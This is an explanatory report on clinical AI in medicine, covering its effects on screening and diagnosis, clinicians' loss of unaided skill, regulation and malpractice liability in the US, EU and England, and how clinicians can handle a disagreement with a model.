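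Letting AI make the recall decision as well might find more cancers but cause more false alarms. In a newer study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system reading alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is about ten extra recalls for every two extra cancers, whereas the Swedish combination added roughly one recall for each extra cancer. The Swedish comparison was with two readers rather than one, but the results suggest that the radiologists' final decision helped keep false alarms down.

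The Swedish radiologists were mostly experienced, worked at one centre, and used one AI product and one make of scanner. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists come to regard the software as safe.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

Evaluations of language models are usually retrospective, as Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, and few have tracked patients' outcomes. The main exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics.

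The clinics' staff included 103 clinical officers, practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care without a full medical degree. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them a tool called AI Consult. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, AI Consult checked each note as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red alert if its assessment differed from the clinician's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians chose which advice to adopt.

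*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier, non-randomised comparison covering 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, reviewers who didn't know who had used the tool also rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had used it. But ReachMD, a medical education site, reports that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant.

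The better decisions may still have helped patients. With 9,691 patients and a failure rate of 2%, preventing one failure in ten would have spared only about ten patients, too few to distinguish from chance. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and a missed chronic disease may do no harm for years. But a large short-term benefit looks unlikely, and the result is a reason not to treat higher scores on written cases as proof that patients will be healthier.

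### What happens to unaided skill

A clinician who relies on a model may also get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which the software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

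In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres had done without AI. They compared those done in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because the researchers didn't randomise anyone and the mix of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have changed once the software was available. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last. The endoscopists may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the software was off, in which case a reminder might help more than retraining.

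If the decline is real, AI could still do more good than harm overall. Suppose AI adds nine percentage points to detection when it is on, as in the second trial, and regular use lowers detection by six points when it is off. Total detection would rise as long as endoscopists used AI in more than 40% of procedures. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals.

The average also leaves out the endoscopist's value as a check on the software. If doctors become worse at spotting growths unaided, they will probably catch fewer of the ones the software misses. Froomkin and colleagues predicted that expertise would be lost over a generation, as hospitals replaced specialists. The Polish study raises the possibility that the loss begins within months, among doctors who have not been replaced.

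### What predicts a good override

Expertise helps clinicians resist wrong advice. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the AI suggested a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect outputs. But even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so seniority alone is a poor reason to trust an override. In the kidney trial, the benefit of AI didn't differ clearly by experience or specialty, although it was too small a trial to rule out a difference.

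According to the same review, people defer more when an output is harder to check. A radiologist can look again at a highlighted spot in seconds, while checking an unfamiliar diagnosis may take as much work as making it. Clinicians are therefore more likely to miss an error in the diagnosis than in the highlighting, even if they are equally suspicious of both.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that the best reason to override a model is information it lacked. Experiments on written cases can't test this because they give the clinician and the model the same facts, but the Swedish trial provides limited evidence. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 440 whose scores were below 10, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The software had only the images. The 440 recalls found 36 cancers, or about one in every 12 recalls. Being right that often is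 reasonable for a doctor ordering extra tests, though it would be terrible for one cancelling them.

Feedback is the hardest of the three to get. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone outside the company evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern.

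The outcomes clinicians do see can also mislead them. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman learns of the mistake within weeks, but one who wrongly dismisses an AI flag may not find out for two years, if ever. A short run of correct recommendations is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of being right in ten cases in a row, and one that is wrong 15% of the time has about a 20% chance. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw such a run before the errors began.

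## Do regulation and liability reform change how far a clinician may defer?

Most rules are written on the assumption that a clinician will review a model's output and make the decision herself. They give little guidance on how far to trust an output that comes without reasons when she can't judge the model from her own experience, and they often leave open who pays if the patient is harmed.

In an annual survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI (AMA, 2026). In the same survey, 81% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023.

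### Rules that expect the clinician to review

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US statute, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them for diagnosis or treatment decisions.

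A product that flags bleeds on brain scans can't qualify for an exemption, however well its results are explained, because it analyses images. The model that predicted bleeds from a head-injury patient's records might qualify, but only if the doctor could review the basis for its prediction. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), urgency also counts against an exemption, since a doctor in a hurry has no time for a review. The agency's January 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the doctor must still be able to review the basis for it.

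A developer can still legally market an opaque model that fails this test, but only with the FDA's permission, which depends on evidence of safety and performance, not on a reason for every output. Federal law even allows something close to full deference to IDx-DR, the eye-screening tool that works without a clinician's interpretation.

The exemption may also allow software that nobody has tested properly. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, reached hospitals as decision-support software without FDA clearance, and only the hospitals oversaw it.

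The review condition is a better fit for language models that cite their sources. Surveys mentioned in KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) suggest that roughly half of US physicians use one such tool, OpenEvidence. A doctor can read the papers it cites, and if they support the answer, she no longer has to rely primarily on the model.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies the ban to clinical algorithms. AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* explains that physicians and hospitals must make "reasonable efforts" to identify discriminatory algorithms and reduce the harm they do. The duty to look for problems covers tools that use variables such as race, sex or age. A hospital can often check whether an opaque model uses these variables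 by looking at a list of its inputs. Checking is harder with images, because a chest x-ray can reveal a patient's age through bone density even if nobody enters it. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA supports the ban but objects to the new duties and possible penalties for physicians.

Some states require review directly. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes a 2026 California law, effective January 2027, that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Eight states also passed laws in 2026 that limit health insurers' power to refuse or reduce coverage based on AI alone.

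The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse those outputs. Hospitals are "deployers", which, according to Cognizant, must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

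These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Reviewing an output that has no reasons

A clinician can review a recommendation by examining the model's reasons, checking the conclusion herself, or confirming that the model is reliable for this kind of patient. Opacity prevents only the first. The radiologist in the stroke case can still look again at the flagged region and find out how often the product is right about similar scans. The AI Act's requirements are mostly compatible with relying on these other two kinds of review, since someone can know a model's limits and reject its output without tracing how the model produced it.

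The AMA has asked for more in a policy reported in Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care*. The policy would require clinical AI tools to give explanations that physicians can understand, and third parties to check that they do. The AMA also holds that a developer's intellectual property should not override physicians' ability to assess its product. The policy might help with models that could be understood if they weren't kept secret, but it would do much less about models that even experts with full access can't interpret. The heat-map experiment also suggests that explanations often fail to protect clinicians from bad advice.

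Checking the conclusion has a different drawback, because some clinicians who use AI can't do it. The AMA's 2024 policy calls for "qualified human" intervention in clinical decisions that AI influences, and the AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A radiologist who reads brain scans meets this definition, but a family doctor who can't read photographs of the retina doesn't. Tools like IDx-DR are useful because they let such a doctor screen patients. If a specialist had to review every output, her patients would have to wait for the specialist again.

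A requirement that clinicians review a model's recommendations also depends on skills that using the model may weaken. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss, and the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres suggests they may be right. A hospital could comply with the law for years while its clinicians became worse at reviewing the recommendations.

The rules also don't always make clear which decisions a clinician must review. In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, but no radiologist reviewed the software's decision that one reader was enough. A law that required a clinician to check that decision could bring back the second reading and remove most of the 44% reduction in screen-reading workload.

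The AMA reports that in June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. But the AMA also maintains the billing codes that American hospitals use, and National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that the AMA has proposed a framework under which hospitals could charge for AI outputs produced without a physician's involvement at the point of care.

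The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework for AI agents, systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence, offers a way to reconcile the two. Its central principle, quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". On this view, a model could act alone on tasks where it has been shown to perform well and only advise on the rest. This is much more sensible than applying one level of oversight to all AI, though the framework is not binding.

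### Does following the rules protect the clinician?

A clinician who complies with all of these rules can still lose a malpractice case. American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, because statutes usually set a minimum standard. A Texas doctor who reviews an AI-generated record but carelessly overlooks an obvious error may have obeyed the state's review law and still been negligent.

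A clinician who breaks a rule faces greater legal risk. In many states, violating a safety statute can be enough to establish a breach of duty if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. In other states, the violation is evidence of negligence. The patient must still prove that the violation caused the injury, so a doctor who skipped a required review could argue that she would have missed the error anyway.

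The AMA warns physicians that relying on a tool whose developer has not been transparent about it will probably increase their risk of liability, and that claiming not to understand a tool is likely to weaken their defence. Choosing a tool with no evidence of clinical validation, or using one on patients it was not intended for, could also lead to a claim. This advice can be hard to follow because many commercial radiology products have no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. A doctor can refuse to use such a product, but she may have little choice if her hospital has built it into the software she uses for every scan.

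California's law could help an employed doctor who overrode a recommendation despite pressure from her hospital, because the hospital must protect her independent judgement. It could also make it harder for a doctor who followed a bad recommendation to argue that she had no choice.

Phillips (2026) points out in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that even voluntary guidance from professional bodies can influence malpractice cases. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work on recommendations about clinical AI in October 2026, and KFF reports that the federation's leaders have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. If professional bodies tell doctors never to defer to a model, a doctor who deferred by default will struggle to find experts who call that competent, even if the model was more accurate than she was.

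### When the hospital pays

A patient may have a claim against someone other than the clinician. The main possibilities are as follows.

| Who might pay | What the patient has to show | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Her care fell below the standard and caused the injury | Competent colleagues would have done the same |
| Hospital, for its staff | An employee's negligence caused the injury | The employee was not negligent, or the doctor was not an employee |
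| Hospital, for its own conduct | It chose, tested or monitored the model carelessly | It tested the model locally and acted on problems |
| Developer, for its product | A defect in the product caused the injury | Software is not a product, the model performed as described, or the developer gave the doctor an adequate warning |

Vicarious liability makes a hospital responsible for its employees' negligence. It changes who pays but not how the doctor should have behaved, because the patient must still prove that the doctor was careless. In England, NHS trusts pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ, so those doctors rarely pay themselves, though they can still be reported to their regulator. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and the hospital may not be liable for them unless the patient reasonably believed they worked for it.

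A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. Suppose a hospital bought the weakest product in the Stockholm comparison without testing it, told radiologists that it was highly reliable, and cut the time they had for each scan. If the model and the radiologist both missed a patient's bleed, the patient could argue that the hospital was negligent, even if the radiologist did as well as anyone could in the time available. Phillips thinks doctors may not be able to assess every tool, but someone in the hospital's procurement team surely owes the doctor and the patient some duty to understand and monitor the tools it buys.

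According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the AMA adopted a policy in November 2026 calling for hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be explicitly responsible if the required use of a specific AI product leads to harmful errors.

The case for making a hospital bear more of the loss depends on what it requires. If radiologists must run the software but are free to disagree with it, they still control the decision. If they must justify every override to a manager, or have too little time to examine a flag, the hospital has taken over part of the decision without formally removing their discretion. The AMA's October framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, such a hospital should bear more of the loss than one that only supplies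 the software.

### When the developer pays

American patients who sue a developer face obstacles. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness, but courts have not always accepted that software is a product. FDA approval can also block many claims about devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review. Developers of most AI devices use an easier route, showing that their device is similar to one already on the market. This route gives them much less protection from lawsuits.

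The learned intermediary doctrine is another obstacle. A manufacturer of prescription drugs or medical devices usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor decides whether to use the product. If the doctrine applied to AI, a developer could meet its duty to warn by telling doctors, for example, that a model performs badly in children. A doctor who ignored the warning could then be liable.

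The doctrine makes sense when the doctor can act on the warning. A warning that the model "may make errors" doesn't help her decide which outputs to doubt, so a court could reasonably find that warning inadequate. The doctrine doesn't excuse a developer that hid a weakness it knew about. It normally applies to claims about warnings, not to every claim about a defective design.

Contracts can protect developers too. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023, SC-2022-0847) was a wrongful-death case involving software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

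The ruling gives every developer a reason to include such a term, whatever it expects doctors to do in practice. A company could advertise its model as more accurate than cardiologists while its licence described the model as an aid to their judgement. The ruling does not bind courts outside Alabama, and it concerned the developer's responsibility, not how far a doctor may rely on screening software. But where courts reason this way, patients have to seek compensation from the doctor or the clinic, which makes deferring to the software riskier for both.

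Some contracts also include an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. If a patient won $1 million from a developer, the clause could require the hospital to pay it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a liability framework the AMA published in October 2026 targets these clauses. Without limits on such clauses, a law that made developers liable might change little, because developers with enough bargaining power could still make their customers pay.

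### Strict liability in Europe and negligence in England

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective model can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, and a doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

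Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output does not by itself prove that a model is defective. If a developer accurately states that its model catches 90% of bleeds and the model misses one, a court might decide that this was one of the expected misses. The patient would then have to prove that the radiologist or the hospital was negligent, or bear the loss. Strict liability is therefore most useful when a model performs worse than its developer promised or fails in a way that nobody should have to accept, such as missing every bleed on images from a common scanner.

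The directive doesn't change what national law expects of a competent doctor either. A doctor who relies carelessly on a model can't defend herself by pointing out that the patient could also sue its manufacturer.

England has not made the same change. In a paper that Phillips discussed in June 2026, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects clinicians, complains of a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. Medical Protection fears that doctors will become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim even when they have little control over an AI system or understanding of it. Doctors could also face allegations of negligence if they rejected AI advice that turned out to be appropriate.

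The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the same gap in a draft statement on AI harms earlier in 2026. It thought product liability would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not AI supplied on its own. Oddly, a model built into a CT scanner might then fall under the Act while the same model sold separately would not.

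The taskforce also emphasised the advantages of negligence law, which lets courts consider what each party in the supply chain did. A court could hold a hospital responsible for deploying a model badly and a developer responsible for exaggerating its accuracy. Phillips finds this flexibility attractive but points out that, without decided cases on medical AI, nobody can predict the result. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review product liability.

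Strict liability clearly helps injured patients, because they don't have to reconstruct who made which mistake inside a complicated system. Negligence law has some merit for deciding how far doctors should defer, because liability depends on what the doctor knew and whether she had a real chance to catch the error.

### What would a shield do to checking?

The AMA's November policy goes beyond shared responsibility by calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect physicians who choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

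One argument for shielding doctors from liability is that they may be unable to detect a flaw in the information behind a recommendation. A model could recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor might have no way to check those inputs. Developers and hospitals can fix such problems for thousands of patients at once.

Changes in insurance strengthen the doctors' case. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a professional liability exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. A doctor whose policy has this exclusion could have to pay for an ordinary misdiagnosis herself because a language model helped write the notes.

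Protecting clinicians from liability would weaken one of their reasons to check AI recommendations. Suppose clinicians receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. They check them all and catch half of the errors, so 250 patients are harmed. A new law shifts liability from clinicians to developers, who improve their models until only 300 recommendations are wrong. Whether fewer patients are harmed depends on how often clinicians still check.

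| Share of recommendations that doctors check | Errors caught | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 150 |
| Half | 75 | 225 |
| One-third | 50 | 250 |
| None | 0 | 300 |

With these invented numbers, the shield helps patients if doctors check more than a third of the recommendations and harms them if doctors check fewer. Doctors have other reasons to check, including concern for their patients and the risk of losing their licence, so they are unlikely to stop altogether. But the experiments on automation bias show that clinicians miss many errors even when they are trying to be accurate, and a shield would not correct that.

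The effect of the liability shield depends largely on what "as intended" means. Manufacturers often instruct clinicians to use an AI product's output alongside their own judgement. If clinicians lose the shield whenever they fail to do so, AI would remain a supplement to their judgement, but the shield would protect only careful doctors, many of whom already have a good defence. If "as intended" only means using the model on the right kind of patient, the shield would also cover doctors who accept every output without checking it, which would make full deference the safest legal choice.

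Protecting doctors who reject AI advice may leave some injured patients with no claim against anyone. If a doctor follows bad advice, the developer can compensate the patient, but if the doctor rejects good advice, the product worked, so there is no defect to sue over. The protection would reduce the penalty for overriding that the juror experiments found, and with it the pressure to order needless tests. However, it should not cover a radiologist who dismissed a reliable flag after a careless glance.

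Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring their systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Phillips warns that a patient may struggle to pursue a claim against a developer that is insolvent or based abroad. Compulsory insurance would help with insolvency if insurers were willing to offer it and the policy covered the patient's claim.

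A narrower shield could protect a doctor only if she had used the model on a suitable patient, had no specific reason to doubt the output, and had made whatever check was practical in the time available. She would still have an incentive to check, but would be protected from liability for errors she could not have found. This would add little to existing malpractice law, under which liability already depends on whether she acted reasonably, but it could make the result more predictable and let a judge dismiss weak claims earlier.

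## What should a clinician do when the model disagrees?

Malpractice law requires a clinician to act reasonably, but it doesn't specify what she should do in the minutes after a model's recommendation conflicts with her judgement. The evidence so far supports a six-step procedure. Each step takes time, so she should spend longer on them when a mistake could do more harm.

### Six steps and what they cost

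The clinician should form and record her own judgement before she sees the model's output, even if only as "no bleed, fairly confident". Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, warn that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could fit her own to it. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. But a separate first reading takes time, and it is hard to keep independent if the model also sorts the queue, because a scan's place at the front reveals that the model flagged it. Committing to an answer may also make her stubborn, like the kidney specialists who kept their wrong diagnoses after GPT-5 had suggested the right ones.

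Next, she should check that the patient falls within the tool's intended use and that its inputs are complete. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes a test on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. When at least five radiologists contradicted the software, they were right 76 times out of 86. Poor image quality can also contribute to disagreement. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, the radiographers' consensus differed from the AI's diagnosis in four of 30 examinations, all with below-average image quality.

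This check takes seconds if the software shows its intended use and the data it received, and much longer if the clinician has to search for them. It is also easy to misuse. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a clinician who looks for a mismatch only when she dislikes the output will find reasons to reject good advice.

The clinician should then ask what information she has that the model lacked. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, distinguish disagreements about which evidence to use, how much weight it deserves, and which outcomes matter most. A symptom missing from the records is a good reason to override the model, and so is a recognisable false alarm. According to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer*, AI often raises false alarms on chest X-rays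 over the shadows of nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. If the clinician can't name a reason of this kind, she is probably weighing the same evidence differently from the model, and its track record should count for more. She may also invent a reason afterwards, which is easier to notice if she wrote down her findings at the start.

The fourth step is to compare the harm of wrongly following the model with the harm of wrongly overriding it, because this determines how sure the clinician needs to be. The comparison will be rough because few hospitals have measured these harms and patients may weigh them differently.

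If the answer is still unclear, she should look for a cheap test that relies on different evidence, or ask a colleague, who should ideally give an opinion before hearing hers or the model's. Asking about every discrepancy would take a lot of time. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two. At three minutes per case, reviewing all 546 would take about 27 hours and correct two reports. In 206 of the examinations, the differences concerned only findings too minor to need action, so a hospital could at least exclude those from review.

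Finally, she decides and records why. This takes a minute or two and creates evidence that a patient's lawyer may use later.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much and the clinician and the model may both be wrong. That is a good objection to a rule that dictates the answer, but these steps leave the answer open, and most of them help to find the cause of the disagreement.

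### The model flags a bleed the radiologist doesn't see

In the stroke case, the radiologist reads the scan, finds no bleed and records this. The software then flags a bright spot near the middle of the brain. She confirms that the patient is an adult, that nobody injected contrast dye (which also looks bright), and that movement hasn't blurred the images.

The software had only today's scan. If a scan from two years ago shows the same spot, it isn't a fresh bleed, and she can override the flag with confidence. If there is no earlier scan, she can measure the spot's density. Dense calcium usually measures well above fresh blood, although faint calcification can have a similar density.

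If the measurement is ambiguous, she has to weigh the danger of giving t-PA against the harm of delaying it. Based on the earlier estimates, a flag from Aidoc's product justifies asking a second radiologist, while a flag from its less reliable competitor justifies only another careful look at the spot. If no colleague can answer in time, the same estimates support withholding t-PA after a flag from Aidoc's product and giving it after a flag from the competitor.

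### The model clears a patient the doctor fears for

The doctor treating the woman with the head injury estimates her risk of a bleed at 10% and writes this down. The model's output is "no bleed". The doctor checks the records the model used and finds that the list of medicines leaves out a blood thinner the patient started last month. The output therefore applies to someone with a lower risk than this patient, and the doctor should order a CT scan. She doesn't have to prove the model wrong first. The scan will show whether there is a bleed, though it takes a little time and exposes the patient to some radiation.

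If nothing is missing and the hospital has found the model accurate in patients with similar symptoms, the output may lower the estimated risk enough to make a scan unnecessary. The doctor could still keep the patient under observation for several hours before sending her home, repeat the neurological examination, and order a scan if the patient becomes drowsy. If the hospital doesn't know how the model performs in such patients, the doctor should order the scan.

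### Why the two responses differ

The radiologist needs a specific reason or a second opinion before she dismisses a reliable product's flag, because if she is mistaken, the patient receives a dangerous drug. The other doctor needs little more than a reasonable worry to order a scan, since the scan will show if that worry is mistaken.

Evidence from mammography also supports taking alarms seriously, whether they come from the doctor or the model. The table shows results for doctors at three levels of seniority, calculated from counts in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*.

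| Readers | AI flagged, reader cleared: how often the AI was right | AI cleared, reader flagged: how often the reader was right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 157 of 236 (67%) | 66 of 83 (80%) |
| Senior residents | 215 of 297 (72%) | 60 of 83 (72%) |
| Junior residents | 502 of 683 (73%) | 97 of 155 (63%) |

In every group, when the clinician and the model disagreed, whichever flagged possible cancer was usually right. But most of these disagreements involved women who had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a much larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

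A clinician shouldn't always follow the alarm, because following it can also cause harm. In the stroke case, it means withholding a drug that may save brain tissue. A clinician would need much stronger evidence to follow an alarm that led straight to brain surgery than one that led to a scan.

### A third algorithm, a second doctor or the patient

Sometimes the clinician still can't settle the disagreement alone after these steps. The medical ethicist John Banja and colleagues discuss this problem in *When Artificial Intelligence Models Surpass Physician Performance* (2022). According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, they suggest using another algorithm as a tie-breaker, much as weather forecasters combine several models.

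Using a second model to break the tie is quick and cheap, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a flag from the first model means a 30% chance of a bleed, and the second model catches 90% of bleeds. If the second model gives false alarms on 10% of patients without a bleed, independently of the first, a second flag raises the chance to 79%. If it repeats half of the first model's false alarms, the chance rises only to 44%. An unexplained second output also gives the clinician no clinical reason to put in her notes, and if it disagrees with her, the patient's lawyer will have two outputs to cite instead of one.

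Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's must seek another physician's opinion, but needs to do nothing more if the AI agrees. They prefer a second doctor because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, whereas an opaque model can't respond to an argument. They compare the model to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They wouldn't let the physician adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. But the physician would be foolish to ignore it, since the colleague's record is still evidence.

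Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between a doctor and a model needs justifying too. The two can reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both be wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreement calls for a second doctor, agreement does too, and then AI saves no time.

A doctor and a model can agree and both be wrong, but agreement doesn't necessarily need the same check as disagreement. In the multicentre study of brain bleeds, no bleed was missed by both the doctor and the model, so reviewing only the disagreements would have sent every missed bleed to a second reader. Where a doctor and a model are more likely to make the same mistake, a hospital could also review a random sample of the cases in which they agree.

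A second opinion can also come too late or add a third view. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a stable 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A model recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the patient's physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. A colleague might recommend another treatment, and waiting for that opinion could harm the patient. Delay is less of a concern here than in a stroke, because Dr Parker planned to wait and monitor the patient anyway.

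Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might lead Dr Parker to compromise, for example by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. This could be sensible, but a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two recommendations. It needs its own evidence, because it could cause bleeding without treating the clot properly.

Some hospitals compare the radiologist's opinion with the AI's only after she has finished. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that alerts staff to unintended discrepancies on urgent CT scans. AuntMinnie reports on a company that compares each signed report with the AI's output and sends discrepancies to a second radiologist, although the original radiologist decides whether to change the report. Waiting keeps the first reading independent, but a stroke patient may already have received t-PA by the time anyone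 notices the discrepancy.

The patient can help resolve a disagreement about values. Dr Parker's patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and may fear another bleed more than a clot. Banja and colleagues think many patients would trust a doctor more for being honest about the uncertainty. But Berz points out that it's unreasonable to ask patients to choose between rival experts they aren't equipped to assess. Patients can say which risk worries them more, but they can't judge whether a bright spot is blood or calcium, and many stroke patients can't take part in the discussion.

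The best way to resolve a disagreement therefore depends on its cause. If the model lacked a fact, the clinician should supply it or take it into account herself. If she and the model weigh the same evidence differently, she should ask a colleague. If the choice depends on values, she should ask the patient. Berz suggests automatically referring high-stakes decisions to a human reviewer, especially when the model's reported confidence is low.

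None of this helps a clinician who can't form her own opinion, such as a family doctor using software to screen for diabetic eye disease. Kempt and Nagel accept that when no doctor is available, the need for care can outweigh their concerns about responsibility. Banja and colleagues want the vendor of an autonomous tool to accept full liability for its wrong decisions. The company behind IDx-DR accepts liability for the tool's output, but not for the care that follows.

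### What a court can infer from missing records

If the patient is harmed and sues, the court may need to know what the model's output was and how the clinician responded. If that evidence is missing, an English judge can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the evidence would have counted against the party that should have kept it.

*Keefe*, the 2010 noise case, shows how this can help a claimant. Thomas Keefe, a ship's cook for more than 35 years, blamed his hearing loss on noisy ferries. He died before the trial, but his widow won £3,180 on appeal, as Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reports. The employer had not made the required noise measurements, so the judges said a court should treat the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the employer's "critically".

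Later cases have limited this principle. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge considered how closely the missing evidence was connected to the alleged breach of duty, and what other evidence was or could have been available. The defendant had no duty to keep the missing call log, so the log's absence did not support the inference the claimant wanted. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), a factory had no noise surveys from about 40 years earlier. According to Keoghs' *Lost in Time* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge could rely on an engineer's estimate from a similar factory instead.

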